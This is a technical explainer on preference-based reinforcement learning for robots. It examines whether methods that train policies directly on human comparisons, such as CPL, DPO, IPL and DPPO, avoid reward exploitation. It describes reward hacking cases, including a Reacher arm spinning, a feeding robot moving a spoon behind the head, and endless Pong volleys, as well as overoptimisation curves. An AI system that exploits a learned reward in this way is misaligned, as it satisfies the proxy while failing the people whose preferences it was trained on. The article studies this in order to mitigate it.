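# Training robot and control policies directly on preferences: does removing the reward model prevent reward exploitation?

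## Learned rewards in robot control and how they are exploited

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains robots, simulated bodies and game-playing programs from human choices. It suits tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it, such as scrambling an egg. People watch pairs of short clips and pick the one they prefer. In the standard version, a neural network called the explicit reward model learns from those choices to score behaviour, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that scores as high as possible. Because the reward model is an estimate with errors, a policy can score well through behaviour that the people who made the choices would reject. Researchers call this reward exploitation or reward hacking. Direct preference methods drop the separate reward model and train the policy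 on the comparisons themselves.

### A robot arm as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities p(s′|s, a) for the next state, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In Reacher, a standard simulated test, a two-jointed robot arm has to bring its tip to a target. The state holds the angles and speeds of the joints and the offset between tip and target. An action applies a torque to each joint. The reward at each step is the negative of the distance from tip to target, minus a penalty for large torques.

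A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards that it collects,

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

and the goal is the policy with the highest expected return. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under the policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the arm first takes action a and follows the policy after that. Their difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage: how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Suppose the tip is to the left of the target and V(s) is −5. A torque that swings the tip to the right and leads to an expected return of −4 has an advantage of +1, and one that swings it further away and leads to −8 has an advantage of −3.

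### Why missing actions are dangerous offline

Much of the work on preferences in robotics is offline, meaning that the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions (state, action, next state) without trying anything on the robot. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, explain that this is practical because exploring with an untrained policy is costly or dangerous in the real world, while earlier data are often available. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the difficulty as answering "what if" questions, because the algorithm has to judge actions whose outcomes were never recorded.

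Offline Q-learning can overestimate the value of actions missing from its dataset because of how it computes its targets. It fits Q(s, a) to the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over every possible action a′, recorded or not. If the arm's dataset contains only gentle torques, the Q-network still outputs a value for a violent one, and nothing in the data corrects it. Even if the network's errors are as often too low as too high, the maximum tends to select a value that is too high. The inflated value then enters the target for the preceding state, and the error spreads backwards through the task. An online learner would try the violent torque, do badly and lower its estimate, but an offline learner can't try it. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this problem extrapolation error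 and attributes it to choosing actions by a learned value without regard to how accurate that value is.

The reward in this account is the true reward. A policy trained to maximise a learned estimate of either reward or value can learn behaviour for which the estimate is too high, so removing the reward model does not by itself remove every estimate the policy could exploit.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), the algorithm of Kostrikov and colleagues, avoids the problem during value learning because it never evaluates Q on an unrecorded action. It first fits V(s) to the Q-values of recorded actions with a lopsided squared error. Writing u for Q(s, a) − V(s), the loss is

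|τ − 1(u < 0)| u²

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5 this is ordinary least squares and V is an average over the recorded actions. At τ = 0.9 an action better than V weighs nine times as much as one worse than V, so V rises towards the best actions in the data, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches their maximum. Next, IQL fits Q(s, a) to r(s, a) + γV(s′) by ordinary squared error, which averages over lucky and unlucky transitions. The policy comes last. It imitates the recorded actions, with a weight on each that grows exponentially with its advantage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws from IQL the lesson that offline learning can improve a policy without explicitly maximising over actions that the data do not support.

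### From comparisons to a policy

IQL needs a reward for every recorded transition. In preference-based learning the data has no rewards, so the two-stage pipeline infers them from comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended this existing approach to deep networks and to harder tasks than earlier work had managed.

Each comparison is between two segments, which are short sequences of states and actions σ = (s₁, a₁, …, sₖ, aₖ) cut from longer trajectories. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors each segment as a video clip of one to two seconds, and the contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer a query. They could choose either clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them.

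A preference model then links each choice to a reward. Let G(σ) be the partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers segment σ¹ to segment σ² as

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp G(σ¹) / [exp G(σ¹) + exp G(σ²)].

If two clips have equal partial returns, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same logic to predict which player will win. The formula assumes that people's preferences depend on partial return. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) replaces partial return with regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of optimal behaviour.

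To fit the reward model r̂, the algorithm puts its predicted rewards into the formula and minimises the cross-entropy, the sum over all comparisons of

−log P̂(preferred segment ≻ rejected segment).

The loss for a comparison is 0.31 if the model gave the preferred clip a 73% chance of being chosen and 1.31 if it gave it 27%, so training raises the predicted reward of preferred clips relative to rejected ones. The labels don't show which moment in a clip earned the preference. The comparisons also don't determine the absolute level of the reward, because adding the same constant at every step of two equally long clips leaves the probabilities unchanged. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in general, only differences in reward are identifiable from pairwise data.

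In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward. Christiano and colleagues ran both stages at the same time. The policy acted in the simulator, people compared clips of its latest behaviour, and the reward model kept learning from the new labels. On eight simulated robotics tasks, they used 700 human comparisons per task and nearly matched the results of training on the true reward.

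P-IQL (preference IQL) is the offline version of this pipeline and the usual baseline for direct preference methods in control. It fits r̂ to the comparisons, uses r̂ to assign a reward to every recorded transition, and runs IQL on the result. Hejna and colleagues count four functions it must learn: a reward, a Q-function, a value function and a policy. They took their implementation from Hejna and Sadigh's *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023), which argues against the pipeline partly because errors in the reward pass to the Q-function and then to the policy. The baseline's results also vary with tuning and between runs. On one dataset for a simulated one-legged hopper, the version Hejna and Sadigh tuned themselves reached a normalised score of 70.2, against 11.6 in an earlier group's report of the same design, but its standard deviation across five runs was still 35. Training the reward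 network too little or too much hurt the final policy.

Both of IQL's value losses use only recorded actions, so in P-IQL the reward network r̂ scores only state–action pairs from the data. This leaves a policy less room to exploit r̂'s errors than online training does. Some room remains because the pool of recorded transitions can be much larger than the set of clips that people compared, and r̂ must extrapolate to the rest of the pool.

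### Three faults that pass for exploitation

Strictly, reward exploitation means that a policy raises its score under a learned reward while its true return stalls or falls. Researchers apply the term to failures with different causes, and whether removing the reward model helps depends on the cause.

One cause of reward exploitation is that the policy reaches inputs on which the reward model is wrong. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. They called this reward predictor "offline", although the agent kept playing. As the agent's play changed, it met situations missing from the early clips, and the predictor captured only part of the true reward. In some runs the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The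 labels came from the game's own score, so human error cannot explain the result.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, deliberately tested the same weakness by freezing reward models from successful training runs and training new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, three games that demand a lot of exploration, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. Earlier agents had done well with the same reward models as long as new comparisons kept arriving. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when feedback was frozen, and they attribute the difference to annotators being able to penalize an exploit once it appears in the clips. Purely offline training does not allow this correction, because the policy produces no new clips for annotators to judge.

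A reward model can also learn a spurious feature, one that accompanies good behaviour in the data but does not make it good. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model for Reacher on 52,326 comparisons, and it predicted 96.6% of held-out comparisons correctly. The policy that maximised it folded the arm and spun very fast. That policy succeeded in 10% of trials, against 82.7% for a policy trained on the true reward. The policy search had worked, since the spinning policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward and the competent one only 3.4. The model's input included joint angles and speeds, which the true reward does not use, and performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed such features.

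Their feeding task shows the mechanism more plainly. A robot has to bring a spoon to a person's mouth, and nearly all the recorded attempts approach from the front, so the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth tracks preference about as well as the absolute distance does. The reward model learned the signed difference and reached 97.6% test accuracy, but the policy moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward confusion.

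In practice the two faults often occur together. A spurious feature does little damage on the clips that people compared, but Tien and colleagues found that optimisation drove the policy away from those clips, into regions where the feature no longer tracks the true reward. The faults have different origins, though. The confusion starts in the comparisons, which don't separate the real cause of a preference from a feature that accompanies it, so any network that learns from the same comparisons faces the same ambiguity. Tien and colleagues cite earlier work that found causal confusion in behavioural cloning, which imitates recorded actions and has no reward model. In that work, extra information in the input made policies worse.

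Finally, the labels may be wrong. Ibarz and colleagues distinguish labelling mistakes from a mismatch between what the annotator wants and what the task rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human annotator penalised the character's death, but the game score does not. This mismatch and the game's sensitivity to label errors help explain why human labels failed there while labels computed from the score succeeded. Annotators also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, which created "reward pits" that trapped it in repetitive behaviour. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, but this does not correct a consistent bias. A reward model or policy that fits biased labels perfectly will reproduce the bias.

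Only one of these causes, the policy reaching inputs where the reward model is wrong, clearly requires a separate model to maximise. Optimising for high scores leads the policy to the model's errors in regions nobody labelled. Spurious features and wrong labels come from the comparisons, which direct preference methods also use.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is a broader term than exploitation. It covers any case in which true return falls as training on a preference objective continues or the policy moves further from its starting point, with or without an explicit reward model. In the best-known measurement, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as a language model maximises a learned reward. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters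 in place of human judgement. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with the gold model, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and then optimised language models to maximise the proxy rewards.

To express how far a policy had moved, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

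R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each setting and R = 0 is the score of the initial policy. The score rises, reaches a peak and falls. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the formula returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. Beyond that distance the policy is worse than before training, by the gold standard, even though the proxy score has gone up. In the experiments α hardly depended on the size of the proxy model, while β changed smoothly with it. A penalty on KL divergence, the common safeguard, had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

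The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near that point. Sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score produced a different curve, d(α − βd), so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Their experiments used text, so they do not establish that the same curve holds for a robot arm, where every action changes the states that follow.

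Training a robot control policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, may prevent reward exploitation or may only move the errors into the policy. The outcome depends on how well the data cover what the policy will do and whether the assumed model of human choice is right. Any answer also has to be checked against measured results in control.

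## The case for training the policy directly on preferences

The strongest case for dropping the reward model in robot control is Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), a method by Hejna and colleagues. It trains a policy on pairs of clips with a single classification loss and needs no other network. Mathematically, if people choose between clips in a certain way, their choices already describe the best policy, so a separate reward model is unnecessary. The argument that CPL prevents exploitation is less formal, and Hejna and colleagues do not make it. It starts from the absence of a separate reward model in training.

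### Preferences that follow regret

The Bradley–Terry formula needs a score for each clip, and the standard pipeline uses partial return. Suppose a robot arm earns a reward of 1 for opening a drawer and 0 at every other step. In one clip the hand moves towards the handle, and in another it moves away. Both clips end before the drawer opens, so both partial returns are 0. The formula therefore gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, although almost anyone would choose the first.

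Regret separates the two clips. Let A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) be the optimal advantage, which is the advantage of an action when the policy in question is the best possible one. Moving towards the handle is about as good as optimal behaviour, so its optimal advantage is close to 0. Moving away delays the reward, so its optimal advantage is negative. CPL scores a clip by the discounted sum

A\*(σ) = Σ γᵗ A\*(sₜ, aₜ)

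and the clip's regret is the negative of this sum. With σ⁺ for the preferred clip and σ⁻ for the rejected one, the preference model becomes

P(σ⁺ ≻ σ⁻) = exp A\*(σ⁺) / [exp A\*(σ⁺) + exp A\*(σ⁻)].

If the sums are 0 for the clip that approaches the handle and −2 for the other, the formula gives the first clip an 88% chance of being chosen.

Knox and colleagues proposed the regret model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). They report that it predicted real human preferences better than partial return did, and that rewards learned with it led to policies closer to what people wanted. The first algorithms to use it had to estimate gradients against a reward function that kept changing during training, and according to Hejna and colleagues, nobody had tested them beyond simple grid worlds. CPL makes the regret model usable with large neural networks.

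### Replacing the advantage with the policy

The derivation uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. At each step the policy receives r(s, a) − α log π(a|s) instead of r(s, a). The temperature α sets the size of the bonus, so a higher α makes the best policy more random.

In any one state, the best policy maximises the average of Q\*(s, a) − α log π(a|s) over its own actions. The solution makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q\*(s, a)/α). Probabilities have to sum to 1, so each term must be divided by the total over all actions. In this framework V\*(s) is exactly α times the logarithm of that total, which gives

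π\*(a|s) = exp[(Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s))/α] = exp(A\*(s, a)/α).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the identity on which CPL depends:

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a|s).

An action's optimal advantage is α times its log-probability under the optimal policy. With α = 1, an action that the optimal policy takes 60% of the time has an optimal advantage of −0.51, and one it takes 20% of the time has an optimal advantage of −1.61.

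One could instead train a network to output A\* and extract a policy from it afterwards. Hejna and colleagues call this the naive approach. The network would be valid only if exp(A/α) summed to 1 over all the actions in every state, and enforcing that for a large network over continuous torques is intractable. A policy network meets the condition automatically because its outputs are probabilities. CPL therefore puts α log π into the preference model in place of A\*. Writing

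S(σ) = Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ|sₜ)

for the score that the policy gives a clip, the loss for one comparison is

−log { exp S(σ⁺) / [exp S(σ⁺) + exp S(σ⁻)] }.

This is the same cross-entropy that the standard pipeline uses to fit a reward model, with the policy's log-probabilities in place of the predicted rewards.

Take the smallest possible case: one state, clips of a single step, and α = 1. The policy gives the preferred action a probability of 0.6 and the rejected action 0.2, and other actions share the remaining 0.2. Since exp(log 0.6) is 0.6, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first action is

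0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75

and the loss is −log 0.75 = 0.288. If training moves the two probabilities to 0.7 and 0.1, the prediction rises to 0.875 and the loss falls to 0.134. The strength of each update is proportional to the chance that the policy gave to the wrong choice, here 0.25, so pairs that it already orders correctly and confidently hardly change it. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so many policies share the same loss.

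Longer clips work the same way. With α = 1 and no discounting, S(σ) is the logarithm of the probability that the policy would choose every action in the clip, given the clip's states. For each pair, the algorithm feeds the recorded states to the policy network, takes the probabilities of the recorded actions, adds up their logarithms and adjusts the network to widen the gap in favour of the preferred clip. The policy doesn't act during this process. The main experiments used clips of 64 steps. Long clips take a lot of graphics memory because the loss covers a whole clip at once.

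### What the two guarantees assume

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy for a person's reward, given unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model (Theorem 1). The proof starts from the fact that, with unlimited data, the loss reaches its minimum only if the predicted preference matches the true one for every pair of clips.

The single-state example shows why that is enough. Suppose the optimal policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Comparisons between every pair of actions fix the ratios at 3:1:1. An advantage network could match these ratios and still be wrong by a constant, but a policy's probabilities must sum to 1, and only 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 do so in that ratio. For longer clips, the proof sums over all possible last actions. Their probabilities sum to 1 under both the learned policy and the optimal one, so the last step drops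 out and leaves the same statement about clips one step shorter. Repeating this reduces the problem to single actions.

The result depends heavily on the phrase "every pair," which includes comparisons involving every action in every state that some policy can reach. No robot dataset contains all of these. The network must also be able to represent the optimal policy, and training must find the minimum. The discount factor γ must match the one the person implicitly uses, which Hejna and colleagues list as a limitation because γ would be hard to communicate to raters. "Optimal" here includes the randomness bonus, so the recovered policy still sometimes takes inferior actions.

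The theorem also assumes that people's choices follow summed optimal advantages. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) dispute that this sum is regret. They define regret as the best achievable return minus the return that the policy behind the clip would achieve, V\*(s) − Qᵖ(s, a), where Qᵖ is the value under that policy. CPL uses Q\* instead of Qᵖ, so it scores every action as if optimal behaviour would follow it. The two measures differ when the data come from weak policies. An expert might do best by moving to one state and a weak policy by moving to another, so comparisons from the two appear to contradict each other. An algorithm that doesn't know which policy produced which clip may then attribute the contradiction to chance in the environment.

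Cho and colleagues respond by labelling each clip with the policy that produced it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the mismatch they describe arises only when transitions are uncertain. The objection does not affect the proof of Theorem 1, but it is a reason to doubt that comparisons of mixed-quality robot data meet the theorem's main condition.

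Proposition 1 assumes much less. It states that the advantage implied by any policy CPL learns, from however little data, is the optimal advantage for some reward function. Hejna and colleagues call this property consistency. The proof uses the reward r(s, a) = α log π(a|s), where π is the learned policy. The maximum-entropy objective for any policy π′ then equals −α times the KL divergence of π′ from π, summed over the states that π′ visits. A divergence can't be negative, so the objective is highest when π′ equals π, which makes π optimal for that reward.

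This means CPL cannot output advantage values that no reward function could produce, whereas an advantage network trained without the sum-to-1 condition may. However, the proof doesn't depend on the preference data, so it applies equally to an untrained policy. If training went wrong and gave the preferred action a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.6, the policy would still be optimal for a reward of −1.61 for the first and −0.51 for the second, which reverses the person's preference. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show in *From r to Q* that every language model is also optimal for some reward, although that reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved".

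Hejna and colleagues add that more preference data can only improve the implicit estimate of the person's reward. Proposition 1 alone does not support this, because it does not limit how far the implied reward can be from the true one. A policy can be consistent with an implied reward that is wrong, so the proposition does not rule out exploitation.

A corollary of the same proof is a better argument against the two-stage pipeline. If people judge by regret but the pipeline assumes partial return, the network it calls a reward model is estimating A\*. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this confusion. Hejna and colleagues prove that A\*, used as a reward, has the same optimal policy as the original reward, and that looking one step ahead is enough to find the best action. In the drawer task, the estimate would already rate moving towards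 the handle above moving away. The second stage then uses reinforcement learning to work out long-term consequences that the estimate already includes. The corollary also supports the pipeline, though, because an error-free estimate would still lead to the right policy.

### Direct Preference Optimization as the one-step case

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known direct preference method, comes from work on language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as a single action. People compare two responses to the same prompt.

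The derivation starts from the objective that the two-stage pipeline uses for language models: maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref, the model from which preference training starts. The best policy for this objective is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

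Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response. But Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone,

−log logistic( β log [π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Each of the two terms inside the brackets is the implicit reward of a response.

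Hejna and colleagues show that CPL reduces to DPO when every segment is one step long and both segments start from the same state. With no next state, the optimal advantage is r(s, a) − V\*(s). V\*(s) is the same for both actions and cancels, so regret and partial return predict the same choices. Replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty for diverging from the reference policy then gives DPO's probability ratios.

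Under DPO, the predicted preference depends on the ratio of the policy's probability for each action to the reference policy's. In the example above, if the reference gives each of the two actions 0.4 and β = 1, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, and the predicted preference is 75%, as before. If the reference gives them 0.6 and 0.2, the same as the policy, both ratios are 1 and the prediction is 50%, with a loss of 0.693.

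Robot clips rarely fit the conditions under which DPO's cancellation works, because two clips usually start in different states and stop in the middle of the task. If transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, partial return and summed optimal advantage are related by

G(σ) = A\*(σ) + V\*(first state) − V\*(last state).

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues use this relation to extend DPO to language models that choose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The first value cancels because both responses start from the same prompt, and the last value is zero because a finished response has no future reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) gives the same conditions for the two preference models to coincide: deterministic transitions, a shared first state and segments that run to the end of the task.

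In a pair of clips from the middle of a robot task, neither value goes away, so the policy's log-probabilities alone do not give the partial return. CPL can handle such clips because the regret model never includes either value. CPL is therefore more general than DPO, but it relies on an assumption about human judgement where DPO can use algebra.

### What the policy can no longer exploit

When a policy trains online against a reward model, exploitation happens in a loop. The policy tries something new, the reward model scores it, and the next update favours whatever scored well, as in the runs of Ibarz and colleagues with frozen reward models. Exploitation can also happen without a trained policy. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) examines how control by sampling and scoring possible actions can exploit a learned reward.

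CPL breaks this loop because its loss uses only the states and actions in the compared clips, and nothing scores the policy's new behaviour during training. In the single-state example, an action that appears in no comparison can't receive a mistakenly high reward that trains the policy to choose it. Its probability can still rise when training changes the probabilities of other actions, but the loss doesn't reward that rise.

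The difference is smaller offline, where P-IQL doesn't score new behaviour either. P-IQL still extrapolates a reward from the compared clips to the rest of the recordings and learns values from that reward, and CPL avoids both steps. It is hard to say how much damage the extrapolation does. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested reward models on 12 tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. The models differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but the policies trained on them performed similarly. This supports training on one loss, because predicting preferences better did not lead to a better policy. It also suggests that something other than errors in the reward models limited those policies.

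CPL also has no value estimates to inflate, because its only training targets are the human choices. Q-learning builds its targets from its own estimates (bootstrapping). Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, make this argument for long control tasks, where errors in learned rewards and costs accumulate and bootstrapping adds further difficulties. Their method, PRESA, builds on a version of CPL with a reference policy and adds a safe or unsafe label for each clip. It learns from the preferences and the labels without a reward model or a cost model, and they report that it outperformed offline safe reinforcement learning methods that had access to the true reward and cost.

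In that last comparison, the method that trains on the true reward has no reward error to exploit, so PRESA's advantage over it must have another source. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found a similar result for DPO on a text task in which a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. At the same distance from the reference policy, DPO achieved more reward than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in this work, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Both results are evidence that reinforcement learning is a weak part of the pipeline, but not that removing the reward model prevents exploitation.

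The third benefit is that a policy leaves no constant undetermined. Comparisons don't determine the constant in a learned reward, yet it can change behaviour in a task that may end early, because a positive constant encourages the robot to prolong an episode and a negative one encourages it to end the episode quickly. In a policy, the rule that probabilities sum to 1 fixes the constant without further adjustment. In the three-action example, adding log 2 to every log-probability would double the probabilities to 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which sum to 2. But the rule applies to all the actions in a state together, so the probabilities of the compared actions can still rise or fall together if the probability of an action outside the data changes to compensate.

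### What the developers claim

Hejna and colleagues argue that the two-stage pipeline assumes the wrong preference model and that its reinforcement learning stage is difficult. They claim that CPL is simpler, can scale as well as supervised learning, can learn from data produced by any policy, and applies to any Markov decision process. On tasks with camera images, CPL trained 2.1 million parameters in 10.2 hours, while P-IQL trained 9.6 million in 16.5 hours. CPL's success rates were competitive. They do not claim that CPL is immune to reward exploitation.

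Later work in robotics gives similar reasons. *RoDiF* (2026) fine-tunes diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, and cites simpler implementation as the benefit. *SmoothVLA* (2026) applies preference training to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It lists noisy reward gradients, which can make PPO diverge, among the obstacles to reward-based training.

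Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues were unsure how overoptimisation would show up in direct preference training, and asked whether a slight drop in performance during one of their own runs was an example. Others have since made stronger claims for DPO. Cho and colleagues credit it with reducing dependence on reward models that may be imperfect. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) lists reward hacking among the problems DPO was introduced to address, although the original paper gives the complexity and instability of reinforcement learning as its motivation. Yet *Alignment-Aware Decoding* also describes the DPO policy as a by-product of training a reward model, since the loss fits the implicit reward to the same comparisons.

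## Other methods that skip the reward model, and what they still learn

CPL was one of several methods from 2023 that dropped the reward network for offline control. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) learns a Q-function, Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO) learns to predict which of two clips a person would choose, and Offline Preference-guided Policy Optimization (OPPO) learns a vector that represents preferred behaviour. Each of these is estimated from a limited number of comparisons, so each can be wrong. The policy has less opportunity to exploit the errors when training uses the estimate only to score recorded clips than when training uses it to score whatever the policy tries next.

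### Reading the reward off a Q-function

IPL starts from the Bellman equation, by which the Q-value of an action equals its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging the equation gives the reward:

r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

where E is the average over possible next states. If Q(s, a) is 5, the next state is worth 4 on average and γ is 0.9, the implicit reward is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. Hejna and Sadigh prove that, for a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function. A network that outputs Q-values therefore already contains the information a reward network would hold.

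IPL uses r_Q in the Bradley–Terry formula where the standard pipeline uses r̂, and trains the Q-network on the same cross-entropy loss. IPL therefore keeps the partial-return model of human choice that CPL replaces.

A Q-function can fit the comparisons perfectly and still describe a bad policy, because the conversion works for any policy. IPL therefore alternates between fitting Q to the comparisons with V held fixed and moving V towards the value of the best recorded actions, using the asymmetric squared error from IQL. Once Q and V have settled, IPL trains the policy from them as in IQL. The preference loss uses only the compared clips, but the V update also uses the much larger pool of unlabelled recordings.

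The loss needs one more term because comparisons leave the constant in the reward undetermined, as they do in the two-stage pipeline. In an endless task with γ = 0.99, adding 1 to the reward at every step raises every Q-value by 100. The implicit reward can therefore drift upwards during training, and Q with it. IPL prevents this with a penalty on the squared implicit reward, weighted by λ. When Hejna and Sadigh set λ to zero, the normalised score fell from 73.6 to 10.4 on a hopper dataset and from 57.6 to 13.8 on a robot-arm task with a can. They think exploding Q-values were the likely cause of this failure, which occurred without a reward network or any new behaviour.

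The convergence theorem for IPL shows that if the regularised loss has a single minimum and the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm converges, IPL reaches the optimal policy for the reward function that best fits the comparisons under the penalty. A two-stage pipeline with the same penalty would fit the same reward. If that reward overrates some behaviour, IPL will overrate it too when the theorem's assumptions hold.

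IPL does remove a separate training stage, with its own architecture, learning rate and stopping rule. Its results also varied less between runs than those of Hejna and Sadigh's own P-IQL, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2 over eight datasets with human labels. By their count, IPL did as well or better on six of the eight, but on one of the hopper datasets it scored 74.5 against P-IQL's 103.0.

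IPL's performance also often peaked before the end of training and then declined. This overoptimisation need not come from exploitation. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that the Q-function has to fit the preferences and the optimal policy at the same time, so the implicit reward keeps changing while the policy adapts to it. A reward network that has finished training stays fixed.

### Predicting preferences and relabelling the data

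DPPO does not assign a reward to each step. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Zuo and colleagues (2023) question the assumption that a person's preference reflects the sum of rewards over a clip, since people may attend to one part and ignore the rest. When they plotted predicted against true reward for the hopper, a reward model trained on preferences captured the true reward poorly. Predicting preferences is easier than predicting rewards because the labels record preferences directly.

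The preference predictor P̂ takes two whole clips and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first. An and colleagues trained it on between 100 and 500 human labels per task, using a cross-entropy loss plus a smoothness penalty. To compute the penalty, the algorithm cuts two largely overlapping clips from one trajectory and adds (P̂ − 0.5)² to the loss, which pushes the predictor to rate them about equally. Without the penalty, the predictor could rate one of two almost identical clips far above the other.

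The algorithm then draws pairs of clips from the unlabelled recordings and uses the predictor to label them. It treats the clip with a predicted chance above 50% as the preferred one, so a prediction of 51% has the same effect as one of 99%. An and colleagues left out the predictor's confidence because the results were already strong. They list the method's failure to model label noise as a limitation.

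The policy trains on these labels through a distance. For each recorded state in a clip, the algorithm measures how far the policy's action is, on average, from the recorded action. The mean over the clip is d. With d⁺ for the preferred clip and d⁻ for the rejected one, training maximises

log { exp(−d⁺) / [exp(−d⁺) + exp(−λd⁻)] }

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the λ in IPL. Suppose the distances are 0.2 and 0.8. If λ were 1, the fraction would be 0.65, and it would still be 0.65 if both distances grew by 1. The policy could then drift away from every recorded action at no cost. With λ = 0.5, the same drift lowers the fraction from 0.55 to 0.43, so training resists it. On the hopper dataset where An and colleagues varied the settings, both λ and the smoothness penalty were crucial for high scores.

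Like a reward model, the predictor is a learned substitute for human judgement, but the policy has much less opportunity to exploit it. The predictor's label for a pair of recorded clips does not depend on what the policy does. The policy improves its score only by matching some recorded actions more closely and others less closely, so it cannot find a new movement that the predictor overrates.

This method can still learn from wrong labels. In the feeding task of Tien and colleagues, a predictor trained on the same comparisons could learn the same spurious feature, the signed difference between spoon and mouth. It would then label any recorded clip in which the spoon passes behind the head as preferred, and the policy would move towards that clip. The recordings limit the damage because the preferred behaviour is always something a robot has done, but moving away from rejected clips can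 still take the policy outside the data.

An and colleagues also saw a failure in their two-stage baseline, which combined a transformer-based reward model with IQL. With 200 labels on one hopper dataset, the hopper learned to stand still. Their labelling protocol lists keeping balance and not falling as examples of desired behaviour, and a motionless hopper does both. This looks like exploitation, but a failure in policy training could produce the same behaviour. Distinguishing the two would require the policy's score under the learned reward. DPPO had a higher average score than this baseline at every number of labels tested.

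CPL itself used a preference predictor when human labels were scarce. Its main experiments had thousands of simulated comparisons. In the test with human labels, Hejna and colleagues had only 100 or 500 per dataset, depending on the type of data. Following An and colleagues, they first trained a model to predict the user's preferences. They then used it to relabel the D4RL recordings with many more comparisons and trained the policy on those comparisons with the CPL loss.

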